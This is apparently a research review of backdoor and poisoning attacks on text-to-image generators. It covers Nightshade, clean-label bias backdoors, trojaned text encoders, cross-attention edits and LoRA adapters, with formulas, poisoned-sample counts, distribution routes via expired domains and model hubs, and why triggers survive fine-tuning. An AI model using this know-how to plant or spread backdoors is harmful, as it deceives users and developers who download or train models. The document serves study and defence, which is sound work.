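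The full Nightshade attack needs fewer pairs and uses truthful captions. It starts with a real picture of a dog, $x$, and a generated picture of a typical cat, $x_a$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ to the dog picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|<p$$

$F$ is the part of an open generator that converts a picture into numerical features, $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, and $p$ limits how visible the change can be. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, but its features are close to those of the cat picture. The poisoned pairs are also consistent with one another, so they all change the network's weights in the same direction. Ordinary dog pictures vary widely, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

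About 50 of these pairs were enough for a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 pairs raised it above 84%. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's model. When the team prepared 200 pairs with one generator and used them on another, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

These rates measure something easier to achieve than a backdoor. Shan and colleagues count a success whenever CLIP assigns the picture to any class other than the attacked word. If the attack is meant to turn dogs into cats, a picture of neither still counts. Even clean models have a success rate of up to 8% by this measure. An attacker who wants a particular target image may need more pairs.

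The from-scratch model also provided the clearest evidence that clean pairs compete with poisoned ones. When Shan and colleagues added clean pairs related to the attacked word, the number of Nightshade pairs needed for 90% success rose linearly, at about 2% of the number of related clean pairs. They tested up to 100,000 clean pairs, which required about 2,000 poisoned ones. If the trend continued, a word with 986,000 related clean pairs would require about 20,000. That is far more than the 100 or 200 pairs usually associated with Nightshade, but still a tiny share of a collection of 600 million.

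The same line can't hold for a string with no clean pairs, where it would reach zero, because the network needs some examples to learn from. The failure of 100 documents in the language-model experiment also suggests that there is a minimum. The minimum for an image generator is still unclear. Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch but attacked only everyday words, and Yao and colleagues, who did use a rare word, trained no generator. The fine-tuning experiments below don't test a rare trigger in the full-scale pre-training of an image generator either.

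### Truthful captions that leave something out

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web-scale collections, so a few hundred poisoned pairs can be a noticeable share. Naseh, Roh and colleagues used 400 poisoned pairs to make Stable Diffusion models add a chosen feature when two ordinary words appeared together in a prompt (*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, 2024). With "president" and "writing", for example, the model drew a bald president with a red tie. The captions in the poisoned pairs were accurate but left out the baldness and the tie, so the attack is a form of clean-label poisoning.

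The team also included 400 clean pairs for each of the two words alone, so that the model would learn to respond only to the combination. These pairs serve the same purpose as Zhai and colleagues' counterexamples for "I love diffusion", but here they are ordinary training data, which an outsider could supply.

The best-known result, an average success rate of about 93%, comes from generating 1,000 pictures per case from one short prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor reading a book". Naseh and colleagues then ran a more realistic test with 300 varied prompts and 20 pictures per prompt. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared. The figures for a single word are averages across the two words.

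| Trigger words | Planted feature | Both words, poisoned model | Both words, clean model | One word, poisoned model | One word, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 4.4% |
| Chinese, eating | an old person | 68.8% | 43.9% | 36.2% | 27.6% |
| professor, cinematic | a woman | 68.5% | 8.6% | 48.8% | 15.3% |
| president, writing | a yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
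| doctor, reading | dark skin | 80.8% | 18.2% | 32.6% | 13.2% |
| Einstein, writing | a top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 6.6% |

The attack worked in every case, but the size of the effect depended on the clean model's rate. The clean model already drew an old person in 43.9% of the pictures for "Chinese" and "eating", so the attack added only about 25 percentage points there. The planted feature also appeared for prompts with only one of the two words, most clearly for "professor" and "cinematic", despite the clean pairs meant to prevent this.

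Naseh and colleagues also kept the number of poisoned pairs at 400 while varying the training set from 10,000 to 200,000 pairs. They report that the planted feature remained much more common than in a clean model, even in the largest set, where only 0.2% of the pairs were poisoned. This is the closest of these image experiments to the language-model test, though it involved fine-tuning and a much smaller range of sizes.

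The averaging argument helps explain why everyday words could work as a trigger. "Doctor" and "reading" are both common, but captions with both are much rarer, so an attacker can build a fairly rare trigger out of common words. Naseh and colleagues searched a LAION collection of 400 million pairs for suitable ones and found too few for the attack, so they generated their own. The poisoned pairs for one attack cost them between $12 and $18, a price that would deter very few people.

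### A logo with and without a trigger

*Silent Branding Attack*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues, describes an attack without a trigger. The team blended a small logo into training pictures, on objects such as backpacks, and left the captions unchanged. After fine-tuning on these pictures, SDXL sometimes added the logo when the prompt had nothing to do with it. In another experiment, the team tied the logo to a trigger, either the phrase "4K, high quality" or the word "backpack". The table gives the share of generated pictures that contained the logo, for models fine-tuned on a collection of Midjourney pictures.

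| Poisoned share of the data | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Poisoning 5% of the data with a trigger worked about as well as poisoning all of it without a trigger. This fits the averaging argument, since a logo without a trigger competes with every clean picture in the collection.

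An attack without a trigger therefore requires much more control over the data, and someone who contributes a few pictures to a large collection could hardly carry it out. It suits an attacker who publishes a whole dataset. Even when every training picture contained the logo, fewer than half of the generated pictures did.

### Claims of success with ten pairs

Two studies from 2025 report success with far fewer poisoned examples. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) attacked ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a generator with a picture, such as an outline, as well as a prompt. They trained ControlNets on sets of 1,000 pictures, with as few as 1% of the examples (about ten) poisoned. Each poisoned example paired an outline containing a company logo with a sexually explicit picture, so that the generator would produce that picture when a user's outline contained the logo.

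With 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded 90–91% of the time on pictures of everyday objects. On faces, it succeeded 64% of the time with one version of Stable Diffusion and 98% with another. More poison didn't always help. Raising the share to 5% lowered the second version's success rate on faces from 98% to 74%. The ordering of these figures is not very reliable, because there were only 100 test pictures per dataset and the training runs had different lengths.

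The trigger was part of a picture, so these results don't show how many pairs a text trigger needs. The training also favoured the attack. The models could see each poisoned example up to 100 times. Lapid and Dubin stopped training early if the backdoor worked on every validation picture, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor couldn't do. They describe an attacker who controls only some of the data, yet they assume that victims download a finished ControlNet instead of training their own. In that case, the attacker could control the whole training process.

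The other claim, about text triggers, comes from Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they report a success rate above 90% with only ten poisoned pairs. Their triggers are everyday words, such as "cat" in "A mouse and a cat", that are already strongly associated with other pictures. To overcome these associations, the team slightly alters the target pictures so that CLIP places them closer to the poisoned captions.

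This result is striking because common words should be the hardest to attack. But uploading ten pictures to the web might not have the same effect as using ten pairs in training. Dai and colleagues cite uncurated public datasets as a motivation for the attack, but the last of its three stages is to train the backdoored model on the prepared pairs, so it is unclear whether someone who supplied only the pairs and left the training to an unsuspecting developer would get the same result. If the ten pairs make up much of the training data, the finding is closer to the personalisation attacks, in which the attacker ran the training.

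*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a clean-label attack, meaning that the captions still match the pictures. The attack combines nearly invisible changes to the pictures with a trigger made from synonyms and altered sentence structure. The abstract claims high success but gives neither a rate nor a number of pairs. It also calls the method the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image models. Whether that is right depends on the definition, since Naseh and colleagues had already used truthful captions. The use of sentence structure as part of the trigger seems to be new, and an attacker could add it to captions without using any unusual string.

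### How an outsider's pictures reach the training set

The most open route is web scraping, where a picture's caption can be its alternative text, the description that a web page attaches to it. The attacker doesn't know which sites a developer will scrape or when, and Shan and colleagues expect that many poisoned pictures would never enter a training set. The experiments report only how many poisoned pairs the model trained on, so an attacker would have to post more. Some pairs would also fail the checks that developers run on captions. Naseh and colleagues applied the same CLIP threshold as LAION's 400-million-pair collection and discarded about 20% of their generated pictures as poor matches for their captions.

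Expired web domains give an attacker more control over what enters the training data. Some large datasets are lists of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list expires, somebody else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, knowing in advance that developers will visit them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness. Souly and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that attackers can feasibly alter training data on the public web.

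Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions already on the dataset's list. This is enough to replace dogs with cats or to add a logo. It is much less useful for planting a rare trigger, because the attacker would need to find a domain whose captions already contained the string. An attacker who relies on ordinary scraping can write the caption but is less certain that the pair will be included.

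An attacker with only a few poisoned pairs can probably deliver them most easily through a shared fine-tuning dataset. Users exchange these datasets on platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai, and Jang and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a popular kind of dataset, alters some of the pictures and uploads it again. If a victim trains on the whole dataset, the attacker has chosen both the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the data, but the victim still chooses the starting model, the learning rate and the length of training.

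Developers also update finished models with new data, because starting again is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and note that versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each continued from an earlier version. An update may contain far fewer clean pairs than the original training, so the same number of poisoned pairs would make up a larger share of the data. People involved in building a model could also supply poisoned data. Naseh and colleagues consider a malicious employee, and Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors who write fine-tuning data for language models, though they note that researchers have studied this risk less.

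Poisoned data can also spread without further effort by the attacker. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned new models on pictures from their poisoned models. In the strongest of four trials, the logo appeared in 51% of the first model's pictures and 43% of the second's. In the weakest, the rate fell from 18% to 7%. People who share generated pictures could therefore pass on a logo without noticing it. A text trigger would be harder to pass on this way, because the new captions would also have to contain it.

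### Use outside the laboratory

Nightshade is the clearest example of a poisoning tool in public use. Shan and colleagues released it as an app for Windows and Mac, and report 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They also talked with companies in several creative industries about using it. Nightshade is a deterrent, though, and does not plant a hidden trigger.

The downloads show strong demand, but not how many altered pictures are online or whether a developer has trained on enough of them to damage a model. The 2% relationship suggests that supplying enough pictures would be difficult for a common word. A less common subject, or the name of an artist with few pictures online, would require far fewer altered pictures. Shan and colleagues demonstrated the damage on models they had poisoned themselves, not on a commercial generator that had collected the pictures from the web.

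None of these studies documents a malicious trigger that an outsider planted in a publicly used image generator through its training data. This isn't evidence that there are none, because the researchers tested models they had poisoned themselves and didn't search public ones for unknown triggers.

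## What can an attacker do by supplying a finished model or add-on?

Most published attacks on image generators assume the attacker supplies a finished model, partly because so many people download models instead of training their own. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds that anyone who redistributes a model already has its weights. It illustrates the danger with an account called "runwaym1", which differs by one character from "runwayml", the name on an official Stable Diffusion release.

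Assuming that the attacker supplies a finished model or add-on also makes research much faster. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in one second, while doing so with BadT2I took them about 12 hours. Training a generator from scratch on poisoned web data would take far longer.

Success rates from these attacks can be far higher than poisoned pairs achieve on their own. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters, which are small files that users load on top of a generator. They poisoned 30% of the training pairs to tie the phrase "cool car" to a cat, a dog or a plane. With the ordinary loss, the trigger worked 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. The rates rose to 99.8% and 99.6% when the team added its own loss terms, which someone supplying only data couldn't do.

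The 5.4% isn't a general estimate for poisoned data either. The clean pairs also trained the adapter to draw real cars for "car", and an adapter has few weights for separating two such similar phrases. A rare string would probably have worked better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the successful adapter was also nearly twice the size of the failed one, but on SDXL it was only about a sixth larger and the gap in success was just as wide.

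### The text encoder

The attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* changes only the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies, freeze one and train the other with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{utility}} + \beta\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The utility term keeps the two encoders' vectors close together for ordinary prompts. The backdoor term moves the trained encoder's vectors for a triggered prompt toward the frozen encoder's vectors for the target description. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the trigger is a Cyrillic o and the target is the singer Rick Astley, the trained encoder learns to encode a prompt about boats on a lake as a description of Astley whenever the prompt contains that letter.

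The denoising network is unchanged. It draws Astley because it receives the vectors for Astley, so the attacker needs text but no poisoned pictures. However, Struppek and colleagues note that the backdoor fails if the developer has filtered the target out of the training data so thoroughly that the generator can't draw it.

A backdoor's target can replace the whole prompt or change one attribute, such as making the picture black and white. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor, and an encoder with 32 backdoors still produced the right targets in the team's examples. The team also put that encoder into an image search engine, where the triggers retrieved pictures close to their targets. The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture unless the team changed more than one letter, and some attribute changes did not work on celebrities.

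Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, showed that an attacker can alter much less of the encoder. They add a matrix $uv^T$ to the weights $E$ of a single layer, so that its output for an input $x$ becomes

$$(E+uv^T)x = Ex + (v\cdot x)\,u$$

The extra part is large when $x$ points in the direction of $v$, as the trigger's input does, and close to zero when $x$ is nearly perpendicular to $v$. When it is large, $u$ pushes the output toward the target. Making this change took 25 seconds and no training data, and the team reports an average success rate of 91%.

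### The cross-attention projections

EvilEdit leaves the text encoder alone. It changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn each token's vector $c$ into a key and a value, which make up 2.2% of the denoising network's weights. For each such matrix $W$, Wang and colleagues look for a new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

$$\|W^*c_{\text{tr}}-Wc_{\text{ta}}\|^2+\lambda\,\|W^*-W\|^2$$

Here $c_{\text{tr}}$ represents the trigger and $c_{\text{ta}}$ the target. The first term makes the new matrix treat the trigger as the old one treated the target, and the second keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything. For a trigger with a single vector, the solution simplifies to

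$$W^* = W + \frac{W(c_{\text{ta}}-c_{\text{tr}})\,c_{\text{tr}}^T}{\|c_{\text{tr}}\|^2+\lambda}$$

Any other token's vector $c$ passes through the same matrix, and its key or value shifts in proportion to $c_{\text{tr}}\cdot c$. A word whose vector is orthogonal to the trigger's is unaffected, but a similar word's key or value shifts too. In the team's sample pictures, the words "beautiful" and "cat" could each set off a backdoor meant for "beautiful cat". The team fixed this with another term that penalises any change to the keys and values of the individual words. This term serves the same purpose as the counterexamples that Zhai and colleagues used for "I love diffusion".

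With the fix in place, the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" produced a zebra in all 1,000 test pictures. FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. When one model contained five backdoors, they still worked 99.5% of the time.

Other teams got very different results when they ran the same attack. The table below compares success rates for older attacks in four studies, including *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

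| Attack | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 100% | 75.75% | 12.75% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 98.4% | 97.25% | 90.35% | not tested |
| Personalisation | 69.8% | not tested | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 65.5% | not tested | 75.2% |

Differences in test conditions probably explain much of the spread in EvilEdit's scores. Wang and colleagues measured one trigger in one short prompt. Li and colleagues averaged over several targets, with triggers such as "dog" and "car" in 50 prompts, and concluded that editing these projections doesn't generalise well. The model version can matter just as much. In the same study, Rickrolling the Artist scored 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0% on version 2.1. All four teams were also comparing the older attacks with their own, so they had little reason to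 tune the older ones carefully.

### A downloadable adapter

The adapters that Lyu and colleagues attacked use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The resulting file is small. Users of sites like Civitai share adapters for particular objects, characters and art styles, and some adapters have hundreds of thousands of downloads.

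The MasqLoRA attack hides a backdoor in an adapter that otherwise works as advertised. For example, an adapter for drawing a certain kind of car works normally for the prompt "car" but draws a cat for "cool car". The base model's weights never change, so a user could verify every byte of the official generator and still get the backdoor with the adapter.

One of the added loss terms works on the text encoder's vectors, much as in Rickrolling the Artist:

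$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's vector and the target's, and $s_n$ is the similarity between the trigger's vector and the ordinary word's. Training therefore pulls "cool car" toward "cat" and pushes it away from "car". A second change gives poisoned pairs more weight at the noisiest steps, where the overall layout of the picture takes shape. When the first term was too strong, the plain word "car" also began to produce cats.

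Users often load several adapters at once, which could make them interfere with one another. With four backdoored object adapters loaded together, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6%. For art-style adapters, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. The style adapters had unsafe targets such as violence and gore, and individually they succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts also dropped, from 31.2 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles, so a user who combined this many adapters might notice a problem.

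Lyu and colleagues call MasqLoRA the first systematic attack to use a separate LoRA adapter, but Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, VillanDiffusion (2023), as putting word triggers into LoRA. MasqLoRA's main advance is a trigger that is very close to the adapter's advertised subject.

### Triggers without a rare string

A filter could catch many rare triggers by rejecting prompts with non-Latin letters or invisible characters, or by flagging rarely used tokens. But the trigger "cool car" would pass such a filter, and two other attacks don't depend on particular words.

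*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning. The attacker defines a scene by its subject, action, object and setting, and writes several paraphrases of it. The attacker then trains the key and value projections, the same matrices that EvilEdit changes, until each paraphrase gives the keys and values that a clean model would compute for the target prompt. The text encoder stays frozen. To keep part of the scene from setting off the backdoor, the attacker also penalises any change in how the model handles fragments of the trigger prompts.

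The backdoor can respond to wordings that weren't in the training set because the encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. If the vectors for two prompts differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys differ by at most $\varepsilon\,\|W_k\|$, where $W_k$ is the key projection, and a similar limit applies to the values. The team compared 11 wordings of one scene and found that their vectors were close together, and closer still after the value projection. The inequality doesn't guarantee that the encoder will place every paraphrase nearby, so the trigger may miss some sentences with the same meaning. Chen and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the datasets they tested.

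The Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA) uses a sentence structure as its trigger. Zhang and colleagues picked one that is rare in a collection of real users' prompts: article, noun, preposition, article, noun, verb, preposition, noun, as in "A dog in the park runs after butterflies". They had GPT-4o write sentences with this structure on many subjects, then trained the text encoder to output the target's vectors for all of them.

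The team made counterexamples by swapping, adding or deleting words in the same sentences, and trained the encoder to leave its vectors for these unchanged. The two sets share most of their vocabulary, so the encoder must use sentence structure to tell them apart. Another loss term makes the cross-attention maps for triggered prompts resemble those for ordinary ones. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. IBA used sentence structure as a trigger in 2025, before the clean-label attack presented at CVPR in 2026, but its attacker edits the encoder and doesn't just supply data.

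A defence that looks for odd tokens would miss both attacks, because every word in the prompt can be ordinary. Kurita and colleagues' search for suspicious rare words has the same weakness, since no single word produces the effect. Brute-force search also becomes impractical, because a defender can test 50,000 tokens one at a time, but they form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a scene with four elements takes at least a few words to describe.

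Paraphrasing a prompt should leave SemBD's backdoor active, while adding one word to an IBA prompt can switch its backdoor off. This difference matters for detectors that reword prompts. A user might also describe the scene that triggers SemBD's backdoor by chance, which helps an attacker who wants to expose users to the target but makes the backdoor harder to keep secret.

### Side effects on nearby words

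Changing the encoder can also cause the model to draw the wrong image for ordinary prompts whose meaning is close to the target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, recreated a version of *Rickrolling the Artist* in which the trigger makes pictures black and white. When they asked the backdoored model for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, it drew the cat in colour.

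They measured the change in the encoder with a semantic drift score:

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

$f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the clean and backdoored encoders' vectors for the same prompt $x$, so a score of zero means the two vectors point in the same direction. For each style, the team compared 120 prompts related to the target with 120 control prompts about the same subjects that used neutral words such as "photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger.

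| Target of the backdoor | Average drift near the target, relative to controls | 
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

Chen and Zhu trace the drift to the two parts of the training loss. The utility term holds ordinary prompts in place, while the backdoor term pulls many different triggered prompts toward one target. The target's own vector hardly moves, but the encoder has to bend the space around it to fit the triggered prompts in. They describe this with a first-order approximation. If $x_0$ is the target, $\delta$ is a small step away from it and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two encoders, then

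$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx \Delta f(x_0)+J_\Delta(x_0)\,\delta$$

The matrix $J_\Delta$ measures how quickly the difference grows with distance from the target. In the black-and-white case, small wording changes near the target altered the drift more than they did for the controls, and the effect was concentrated in a few directions.

The ratios compare drift with controls that barely moved, so 9.43 doesn't mean the pictures became nine times worse. CLIP scores give a better idea of the visible damage. For the black-and-white attack, scores on related prompts fell by as much as 0.10, about a third, and the average change differed significantly from that of the controls ($p<0.001$). For the dog attack, the difference was not significant ($p=0.83$). The figures hardly support Chen and Zhu's argument that a few dog prompts still failed severely. The worst 5% of related prompts lost at least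 0.026, and the worst 5% of controls lost at least 0.023. At the worst 1%, the controls lost slightly more.

Standard tests miss this damage because few of their prompts involve the target. MS-COCO, for example, has few requests for black-and-white photos, so even a complete failure on them would barely change the average score. A defender with a clean copy of the encoder could look for the damage by comparing the two encoders on many styles and subjects, but harmless fine-tuning also changes the encoder's vectors. The team's fine-tuned control model kept almost the same CLIP scores, but they tested it on general prompts, so the result doesn't show how much harmless training would disturb a particular style.

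The drift also depends on where the backdoor is planted. When Chen and Zhu planted the black-and-white backdoor with Textual Inversion, which leaves the encoder frozen, the CLIP scores of related and control prompts changed very little. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that Textual Inversion leaves ordinary words largely intact.

### Benign uses

Struppek and colleagues also used their attack as a safety measure. They made words associated with nudity the triggers and an empty string the target, so the encoder treated those words as if they weren't there. Other prompts, such as those mentioning a shower, could still lead to nudity indirectly because the denoising network remained able to draw it.

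*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build protection against misuse into a shared add-on. With Textual Inversion, someone can publish a learned token for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and others can use it to put the tower into new pictures. A malicious user could combine the token with "on fire" to make a fake news photo. To prevent this, the publisher can choose "on fire" as a trigger and train the token on two sets of pairs. One set pairs ordinary captions with pictures of the tower, and the other pairs captions containing "on fire" with an unrelated picture.

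This works even if the user runs an unfiltered generator, because the backdoor is stored in the token. However, all the censored phrases must share the same small vector, where they compete with each other and with the subject. The method also can't stop someone who has photographs of the subject from training an uncensored token, so it suits a private person or an unpublished design better than a famous landmark.

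Zhai and colleagues suggest that their work on backdoors could help protect models' copyright. An owner could plant a secret trigger as a watermark, then type it into a suspected copy and see whether the expected picture appears. The watermark would have to survive any further training by whoever copied the model, and this same persistence makes a malicious backdoor dangerous.

### Tampered models on public hubs

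An attacker could use existing sharing sites to distribute such a model or add-on. Li and colleagues counted 114,700 downloads for the most popular text encoder on Civitai and 64,000 for the second most popular. Lyu and colleagues say the main sharing sites generally have no dedicated process for checking adapters for backdoors.

None of these studies documents a backdoored image generator, encoder or adapter that an attacker had placed on a public hub. The teams built the backdoored models they tested. The nearest case is a Hugging Face model with more than 33,000 downloads in a month. Li and colleagues report that other researchers judged it very likely to contain a backdoor, but don't say what kind of model it was or whether it produced images.

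The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because a backdoored adapter would seem to work normally until somebody typed the trigger. Even then, a user who got a cat instead of a cool car might easily blame the generator.

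## Why does further training leave the trigger in place?

People who download a generator often train it further on their own pictures before using it. Many backdoors survive this clean fine-tuning, in which every example shows normal behaviour. This is probably because the new data don't contain the trigger, so the model never makes the mistake that training would have to correct.

### A token that the new captions never use

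In the simplest case, the whole backdoor is stored in one token's vector. The text encoder has a table with a vector, called an embedding, for every token it knows. It looks up the embeddings of the tokens in a prompt and passes them to its other layers. The Textual Inversion attacks by Huang and colleagues added an entry to this table and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Training moves each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If the new captions never contain the trigger token, the encoder never looks up that token's embedding. Changing the embedding would therefore not affect the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero.

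Weight decay can still affect an unused embedding. This common training setting shrinks every weight a little at each step to discourage large values. In the optimiser AdamW, each step multiplies a weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay rate of 0.01, the share of the embedding left after 10,000 steps is

$$(1-0.00001\times 0.01)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.999$$

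or 99.9%. Halving the embedding would take almost seven million steps. Even with ten times the learning rate and ten times as many steps as in the example, about 90% would remain.

A backdoor can stop working even if the trigger's embedding stays the same, because further training may change the layers that process it. Most attacks also store the link between the trigger and the unwanted image in those layers, whose weights every prompt uses.

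### A tie in shared weights

A training step on a clean prompt changes weights that a triggered prompt also uses, so it can change the triggered output too. To see by how much, suppose the model's output is a single number $f(x)$ for a prompt $x$, the correct output is $y$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output for $x$. For a triggered prompt $x'$, the output then changes by approximately

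$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

The change is small if the model makes almost no error on the clean prompt, because $f(x)-y$ is then small. It is also small if the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on different weights, or on the same weights in unrelated ways, because the dot product is then small.

A well-made backdoor tends to meet both conditions. The attacker wants the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts, so there are few errors for training on clean data to correct. The attacker also wants ordinary words not to set off the backdoor, and so must keep the trigger separate from those words inside the model.

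EvilEdit, the attack that rewrites the cross-attention projections, shows that the property that hides a trigger can also help it survive further training. The edit shifts an ordinary token's key or value in proportion to $c_{\text{tr}}\cdot c$, the dot product of the trigger's vector and the token's. If a user later trains the same projection on that token, the trigger's key or value shifts in proportion to the same dot product. When the dot product is near zero, the edit therefore has little effect on the ordinary token, and training on that token has little effect on the trigger.

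As a simple example, a model with two weights outputs $w_1$ for an ordinary prompt and $w_1+w_2$ for a prompt with the trigger. The attacker releases it with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=5$, so it outputs 1 without the trigger and 6 with it. A user then trains it on ordinary prompts for which the correct output is 1.2. Training raises $w_1$ to 1.2, but $w_2$ doesn't affect the output for these prompts, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 5. The model now outputs 6.2 with the trigger.

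| Prompts in the new training data | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output without trigger | Output with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the attacker's model) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| ordinary only | 1.2 | 5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| triggered only | −1.4 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| ordinary and triggered | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Training on both ordinary and triggered prompts, with 1.2 as the correct output for each, drives $w_2$ to zero. Training on triggered prompts alone doesn't, because both weights affect the triggered output equally. It lowers each weight by 2.4, which hides the backdoor but ruins the ordinary output.

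Some clean prompts may partly resemble the trigger. Suppose they use $w_2$ at a fraction $s$ of its full strength, so the output is $w_1+s\,w_2$. Once $w_1$ reaches 1.2, the error on such a prompt is $s\,w_2$, and the gradient for $w_2$ is $s$ times that error, or $s^2w_2$. If $s$ is 0.1, the backdoor shrinks only a hundredth as fast as it would if the prompts contained the full trigger.

The two-weight model leaves out the random movement of weights during training. An image generator can never predict the added noise perfectly, so individual training steps keep moving its weights even when there is nothing left to learn on average. Since the new data contain no triggered prompts, the loss doesn't penalize the backdoor, but it also doesn't correct changes that weaken it. Clean training can therefore damage a backdoor by accident.

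### Three ways to fine-tune BadT2I

Zhai and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches the example. They planted the landscape patch in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training it for 4,000 steps with the trigger at the start of the captions. They then fine-tuned this model on image-caption pairs from LAION-Aesthetics in three ways: with ordinary captions, with the trigger inserted at a random position in some captions, and with the trigger inserted at the start of some captions, as in the attack. In the last two, each caption had a 20% or 50% chance of containing the trigger.

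To track the backdoor's strength, the team generated pictures using the trigger and measured the squared error between the corner of each picture and the intended patch, with a rising error indicating a weaker backdoor.

| Captions in the fine-tuning data | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| ordinary captions | still working after 10,000 steps, with a patch error of 0.068 |
| trigger at random positions | gradual weakening |
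| trigger at the start | rapid removal, with the patch error rising to a clean model's level |

Training on the same collection quickly removed the backdoor once the captions contained the trigger in its original place. The backdoor therefore cannot have survived otherwise just because the training was too weak to change anything.

The slow decay with random trigger positions seems to come from partial overlap with the planted pattern. A trigger in the middle of a prompt affects only the encoder's vectors from that point on, and its own vector reflects the words before it, so the denoising network receives a similar but not identical pattern. Some random insertions may also have landed at the start of the prompt, which would have weakened the backdoor too.

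An attacker could probably make training with random positions even less effective by teaching the model to ignore the trigger anywhere except at the start, as Zhai and colleagues had done to stop "I love diffusion" from leaking. A defender who scattered the phrase through the captions would then mostly repeat examples the model already handles correctly. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a defender could remove a backdoor by recovering both the trigger and its position. Their experiment did not test this recovery, which is the difficult part, because they already knew both.

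The run with ordinary captions was also a weak test of whether the backdoor survives further training. The new pairs came from the same collection that the team had used for the attack, and the attack's second loss had already kept the model close to a clean copy on such captions, so clean training had little to correct. Training on a new drawing style would produce larger errors and change the weights more.

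The three runs come closest to testing the gradient explanation among these experiments because they varied the overlap between the new data and the trigger. A direct test would calculate $\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$ for many clean pairs and check whether it predicts how quickly different backdoors fade. The experiments on image generators described here measured patch errors and success rates, not gradients, so for these models the gradient explanation is still a hypothesis that fits much of the evidence.

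### A trigger made of ordinary words

SemBD's trigger is the meaning of a whole scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and every word used to describe it is common. If clean data removed backdoors whenever its captions shared words with the trigger, SemBD's backdoor would be easy to remove.

Chen and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model backdoored with SemBD and fine-tuned it on captioned pictures of Pokémon, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. In both cases, the backdoor's success rate started at 100% and stayed above 90% throughout. The triggered pictures matched the target text only slightly less well than before.

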